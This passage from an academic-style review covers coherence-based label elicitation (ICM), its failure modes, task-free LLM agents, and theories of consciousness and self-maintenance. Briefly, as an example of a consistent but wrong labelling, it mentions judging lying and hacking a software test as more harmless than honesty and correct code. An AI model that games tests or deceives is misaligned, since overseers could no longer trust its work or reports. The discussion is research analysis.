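$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)$$

where $D$ is the whole set of labelled claims and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The score is high if the labels all seem to follow one idea. The full objective also subtracts $\mathcal{I}(D)$, a count of contradictory pairs:

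$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. In each opposite pair, one claim must be true and the other false. That leaves four logically consistent labellings out of 16, including one in which lying and hacking are both more harmless. The model's existing concept of harmlessness favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless, because each of those judgements makes the other more predictable.

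The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step the program picks a claim, uses the model to find the most likely label, resolves any contradictions this causes, and keeps the new label if $U$ increases. It sometimes keeps a label that lowers $U$, but less often as the search goes on. It can also return to claims it has already labelled.

The separate step for contradictions is necessary because each one lowers $U$ so little. With the usual starting value of $\alpha=50$, a contradictory pair, counted once in each order, lowers $U$ by 2, the same amount as one label's probability falling from 90% to about 86%.

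The table compares ICM with contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method that searches the activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. The last column shows the result of training on labels from outside the model.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
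| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then used those labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels of commercial quality, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

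ICM comes closer to self-repair than BeliefBank because the model's own predictions about which labels fit together determine which label is changed. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps gradually corrected them. Training then stores the result in the weights, where it lasts. But a program outside the model runs the search, and people wrote the rule for contradictions. Without that rule, on the task of choosing the better reply, the search almost always gave every item the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

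### When a coherent answer is wrong

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM did no better than guessing. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. Nothing the model had learned about good poems favoured mentions of the sun, so making its labels agree with one another could not reveal this preference.

A worse case is a set of labels that are consistent with one another but track the wrong property. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements with two independent labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by leaning instead. That sorting is still coherent, because anyone who has seen a few of its labels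 can predict the rest.

In another test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. The solution was chosen at random, so the agreement had no bearing on which was right, but mentioning it also harmed performance. A good method should also be less confident about questions that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, and no method was reliably both confident about the maths and uncertain about the values.

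Because ICM takes a lot of compute to run, these tests used a lighter substitute that labels the data repeatedly, each time showing the model its labels from the previous round. In earlier research, the substitute's labels were about as accurate as ICM's. ICM might do somewhat better, but its objective also rewards any labelling that the model can easily predict.

The difference between coherence and truth is especially clear in opinion surveys, where the aim is to reproduce a group's views. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a Llama model predicted survey answers slightly better with labels inferred by ICM than with the groups' real answers (81.9% compared with 81.0% on one survey). Labels that were just as accurate but less coherent helped less. On a survey of different countries, the method improved predictions a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no clear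 difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions worse for Brazil. The same model can therefore produce several coherent sets of opinions, some of which may not match the people they are supposed to describe.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why the method works when it does. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log probability, in which each answer depends on the ones before it:

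$$\log P(a_1) + \log P(a_2\mid a_1) + \log P(a_3\mid a_1,a_2) + \dots$$

A set with a high total takes little information to describe, given what the model already expects. Searching for such a set therefore works like the usual statistical remedy for overfitting, which penalises complicated explanations. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the one based on the model that most closely approximates the source of the data gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. The proof covers learning from some correct labels and many unlabelled questions, but for learning with no labels they offer only a conjecture.

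So the information that corrects a wrong label was in the model from the start. If pretraining left a model with a common misconception that fits its other beliefs well, coherence training cannot detect it and may strengthen it.

Qiu and colleagues compare this search to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach by revising their principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two agree. Philosophers have long disputed whether beliefs may support one another or whether that is circular. ICM allows mutual support, because it counts each label as evidence for all the others. It is a clearer case of such support than anything in a forward pass. However, a tightly connected set of false beliefs can also sustain itself, a weakness that Vieira and Gabora accept in their own account.

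### Agents without a task

ICM repairs labels because it is programmed to. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, studied what models do when nobody gives them a task. He set up six models as agents, with memory that lasted between cycles and a way to message a human operator. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. After each cycle, the software restarted the model with the full record and a private note the model had written to itself.

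| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on its own behaviour | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Developed a philosophy of its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one run, o3 began with ant colonies, which find short routes by following chemical trails. It proposed a "negative" trail that would mark bad routes, worked out equations for it and wrote a simulation it could not run. In the last cycle, without having been told that the program contained mistakes, it traced the code by reasoning alone and listed four bugs, including a possible division by zero.

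In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes about itself. The agent identified the failed prediction without help, then described the action as true to its nature and decided to predict only broad categories of behaviour in future. This removed the conflict partly by making its claims harder to refute. In a run of Opus 4.1, by contrast, the operator had to point out that the agent's link to Gödel's theorems was weak.

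These runs offer some evidence of unprompted error detection, though only in a few selected transcripts. They are weaker evidence of self-driven activity. The system prompt told the agents that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so they had a very general task. Some also relied heavily on the operator. Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, while o3 sent 0.7. The software, not the agent, started every new cycle.

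Szeider's agents partly meet Gabora and Bach's condition that a structure's own products take over from the outside stimulus, because each cycle's topic came mostly from the agent's earlier notes. But their activity would end if the software stopped restarting them. No agent tried to continue beyond its session, asked for more abilities or complained about its interrupted existence. Ten cycles are too few to tell whether the projects would have developed further or become repetitive.

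Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and differences between models. The low randomness settings may have made some runs more alike, although Grok 4 showed all three patterns with its randomness set to zero. The results are for models from 2025.

### Recurrence, bodies and workspaces

Several theories attribute such shortcomings to how language models are built. In *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee (2026) combine several leading theories of consciousness into one. In their view, consciousness is what it feels like to be an embodied agent's working model of itself and the world, where that model is coherent in space, time and cause.

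Their notion of a world model is stricter than the one Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use. The model has to predict what would happen after real or imagined actions, fast enough to guide those actions and learn from the results. A network that tracks an Othello board but cannot simulate a move would not qualify, even if its predictions depend on the board.

Safron and colleagues see two main problems with language models. One is that the models lack recurrence, meaning activity that feeds back into the process that produced it. They propose that groups of neurons in the brain fall into synchronised rhythms and pass signals back and forth until they settle on the most likely state of the body and its surroundings. A transformer's forward pass runs in only one direction. The other problem is that the models lack a sufficiently rich body, physical or virtual, through which to act and perceive.

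The generation loop is a kind of recurrence, since the model reads its own output. In a long chain of reasoning, an early guess can lead to an objection and then a new guess. But only the chosen tokens carry new information from one step to the next, a much narrower channel than the exchange Safron and colleagues describe.

They also concede that a network without recurrence can produce the same outputs as a recurrent one if it stacks a separate copy of that network for each step, such as 100 copies for 100 steps. They object that such a stack lacks the closure, robustness and efficiency of the original. Those properties may matter for consciousness, but they are less relevant to whether a model represents a board or a maze, which researchers can test with probes and interventions in either design.

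Virtual bodies count in this theory, so the objection about embodiment has weakened since agents began to play unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra kept track of its character in its notes, and each move changed what it saw next. This is a simple model of a body in a world. However, the games pause while the model reasons, so they do not test whether it can keep up with a world that keeps changing.

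Some theories of consciousness centre on a shared workspace that makes information available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues reported a shared workspace in language models in July 2026. But Safron and colleagues hold that a system with a workspace could still lack any experience unless the workspace also supported a coherent, embodied world model.

The finding may matter more for integration, since a workspace is a natural way to make knowledge from one task available to another. But a model can have a workspace that some of its representations don't reach, and the inert maps that Lepori and colleagues found may be examples of such representations.

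### Acting and perceiving the result

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, makes the link between acting and perceiving more precise. In this theory, living things try to reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense, by changing either the prediction or the world. Someone who expects to be warm but feels a draught can accept that the room is cold or close the window.

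In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models fit this theory, except that their actions feed back into training extremely slowly. Training improves their predictions, much as perception does. Their outputs are actions, because people follow their advice and publish their text. Some of that text later becomes training data, so a model can in principle influence what its successors learn, but in 2023 a new generation appeared only about once a year.

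Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten the loop by training new models on web pages that older models wrote, fine-tuning models on their conversations with users, or updating the weights continuously during use. They counted in-context learning and web search as only a minimal version of the loop, because the weights don't change after release.

Agents that use tools have closed part of the gap. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets the result of its action within seconds. Astra's maze program similarly checked its predictions against the screen. A failed prediction can then lead to a better rule without a person pointing out the mistake. This is real repair for as long as the task lasts, but in most deployed systems the correction does not change the weights.

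The distinction between acting and perceiving is also less clear for a language model than for an animal. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a model's output returns as input in the same form as the rest of its input. They compare this to delusions of control, in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. Chat formats reduce the problem by marking who wrote each message, but they do not mark which of the model's earlier statements were guesses and which it had checked.

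The theory predicts that, as the loop tightens, models will start to change the world to fit their predictions. Today's agents are a poor test of this, because an agent that fixes a broken program may be doing so only because a user asked it to and training rewarded models for doing what users ask.

### Systems that make their own parts

The most demanding standard comes from biology. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that only a system that makes and maintains itself can have goals of its own. A hurricane or a candle flame also keeps its shape while energy flows through it, but an organism uses some of that energy to build the structures that direct the flow.

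Jaeger calls these structures constraints, following work by Montévil and Mossio. An enzyme is a constraint because it steers a reaction along a particular path. In a living cell, metabolism makes proteins and fats. These fold and assemble correctly only in the controlled fluid inside the cell. The membrane and its transport proteins maintain that fluid, and the cell makes both from the products of metabolism. Closure of constraints means that every constraint in the system depends on at least one other for its production and helps to produce at least one other.

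A language model does not have this kind of organisation. Its weights come from a training program, its hardware from a factory and its electricity from a power station, and none of these depends on the model answering well. If its answers about geography become incoherent, the computer keeps running, whereas a cell that stops controlling its internal fluid soon dies. In Jaeger's view, this difference is why an organism's activity serves its own survival, while a program's goals always come from someone else. He would presumably say the same of the projects of Szeider's agents, since a person told them to explore.

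Closure is too broad to define life, though. Two RNA molecules in a test tube that catalyse each other's formation meet the condition, because each is a constraint that the other helps to produce, but they are not alive. The small RAF set of c and d has the same form. A defender of the definition can add requirements, such as a membrane, the use of energy to do work, and an organisation that passes to offspring. The definition then relies heavily on those requirements to distinguish cells from molecules like these.

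Jaeger also grants that computer programs can imitate closure. Some cellular automata reproduce themselves, and in some formal languages a program's operations can rewrite its rules. He thinks such simulations would still not be alive, partly because computers keep software separate from hardware, whereas a cell's genes help to build the machinery that reads them. This moves the argument from how a system is organised to what it is made of. A language model that wrote its own training data would help to produce its next set of weights, but it would still have no part in building the computer it runs on.

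None of this is necessary for a world model. Othello-GPT has one, although it makes none of its own parts. Closure is relevant to whether a system is "self-maintaining", which depends on what has to be maintained. A system could keep its beliefs consistent and up to date while relying on people for power and repairs, much as a patient on life support may still think clearly.

### Hoel's argument from continual learning

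Hoel's (2026) claim in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* is only about consciousness. He argues that no theory that is both testable and informative could count a deployed language model as conscious, because its weights no longer change.

Testing a theory of consciousness involves two kinds of judgement. The theory predicts what a system experiences from the way it works inside. The experimenter infers what it experiences from what it does, such as pressing a button or describing a picture. Hoel writes both as functions from observations $O$ to possible experiences $E$:

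$$\text{pred}: O \to E \qquad\qquad \text{inf}: O \to E$$

Suppose we replace a system with another that works differently but always gives the same outputs. If the theory's predictions change while the experimenter's inferences stay the same, the two no longer match, and Hoel regards the theory as refuted. If no such replacement could change the predictions, the theory only restates the behaviour and is trivial.

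For a language model, Hoel proposes a chain of such replacements. A very wide network with a single hidden layer can approximate the model's outputs as closely as we like, and a lookup table can list them all. A table has no inner workings to base an interesting theory on, so any theory under which it is conscious is trivial. A theory under which the language model is conscious but the table is not makes different predictions for systems with the same behaviour, so it is refuted. Hoel concludes that the model is not conscious.

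On this account, a fixed table cannot replace a system that learns, because the system may answer the same question differently the second time as a result of what it learned in between. Hoel argues that this protection from replacement has to be present at every moment of consciousness, so the learning has to be continual. He presents continual learning as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. He also leaves open whether a model could be conscious during training, and says that attaching a small learning module to a language model would not necessarily make it conscious of its conversations.

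The argument depends on outward behaviour being the only evidence about a language model's experience. Another part of Szeider's study shows how weak this evidence is. Six models rated the experience suggested by all 18 records on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5 gave its own records an average of 1.0, while Gemini and Sonnet gave theirs 8.3. Different models gave the same record anything from 1 to 9. This supports Hoel's distrust of a model's claims about itself, but it is also a reason to look for other evidence. If internal structure can also count as evidence, replacing a model with a table changes both the evidence and the prediction, and the mismatch need not arise.

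In practice, the only way to fill in the table's answers would be to run the original model, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{510}$ possible inputs of just 100 tokens. If the table then produced the sentence "I am in pain", we could treat it as a recording, just as nobody concludes that an audio file is in pain. Hoel considers restricting which behaviour counts, but calls this artificial. He adds that anyone who discounts the behaviour of non-human systems loses the main reason for thinking language models are conscious. That is a fair reply to someone who discounts all such behaviour, but less so to someone who discounts only copied answers.

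Another weak point is where Hoel draws the boundary of the system. He treats the context as an external record fed into a fixed model. Given the same question and history, the model gives the same probabilities, so on his account it has not learned. But he allows changes to a system's internal memory to count as learning. If the system is the whole chat service, including its stored notes, its answer to "What am I allergic to?" changes after the user mentions almonds. Hoel's proof covers only a model without such additions, and it is much less clear what follows for an agent with a memory.

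Some people may also accept a theory that Hoel calls trivial. If consciousness is a certain kind of behaviour, a theory that says so is not false just because it cannot conflict with behaviour. Hoel assumes that an informative scientific theory exists, and says that without this assumption his result would concern only what science can establish.

The argument does not carry over to world models, because researchers do not infer them from behaviour alone. A lookup table could play Othello exactly as Othello-GPT does, but it would have no internal representation of the board for researchers to edit.
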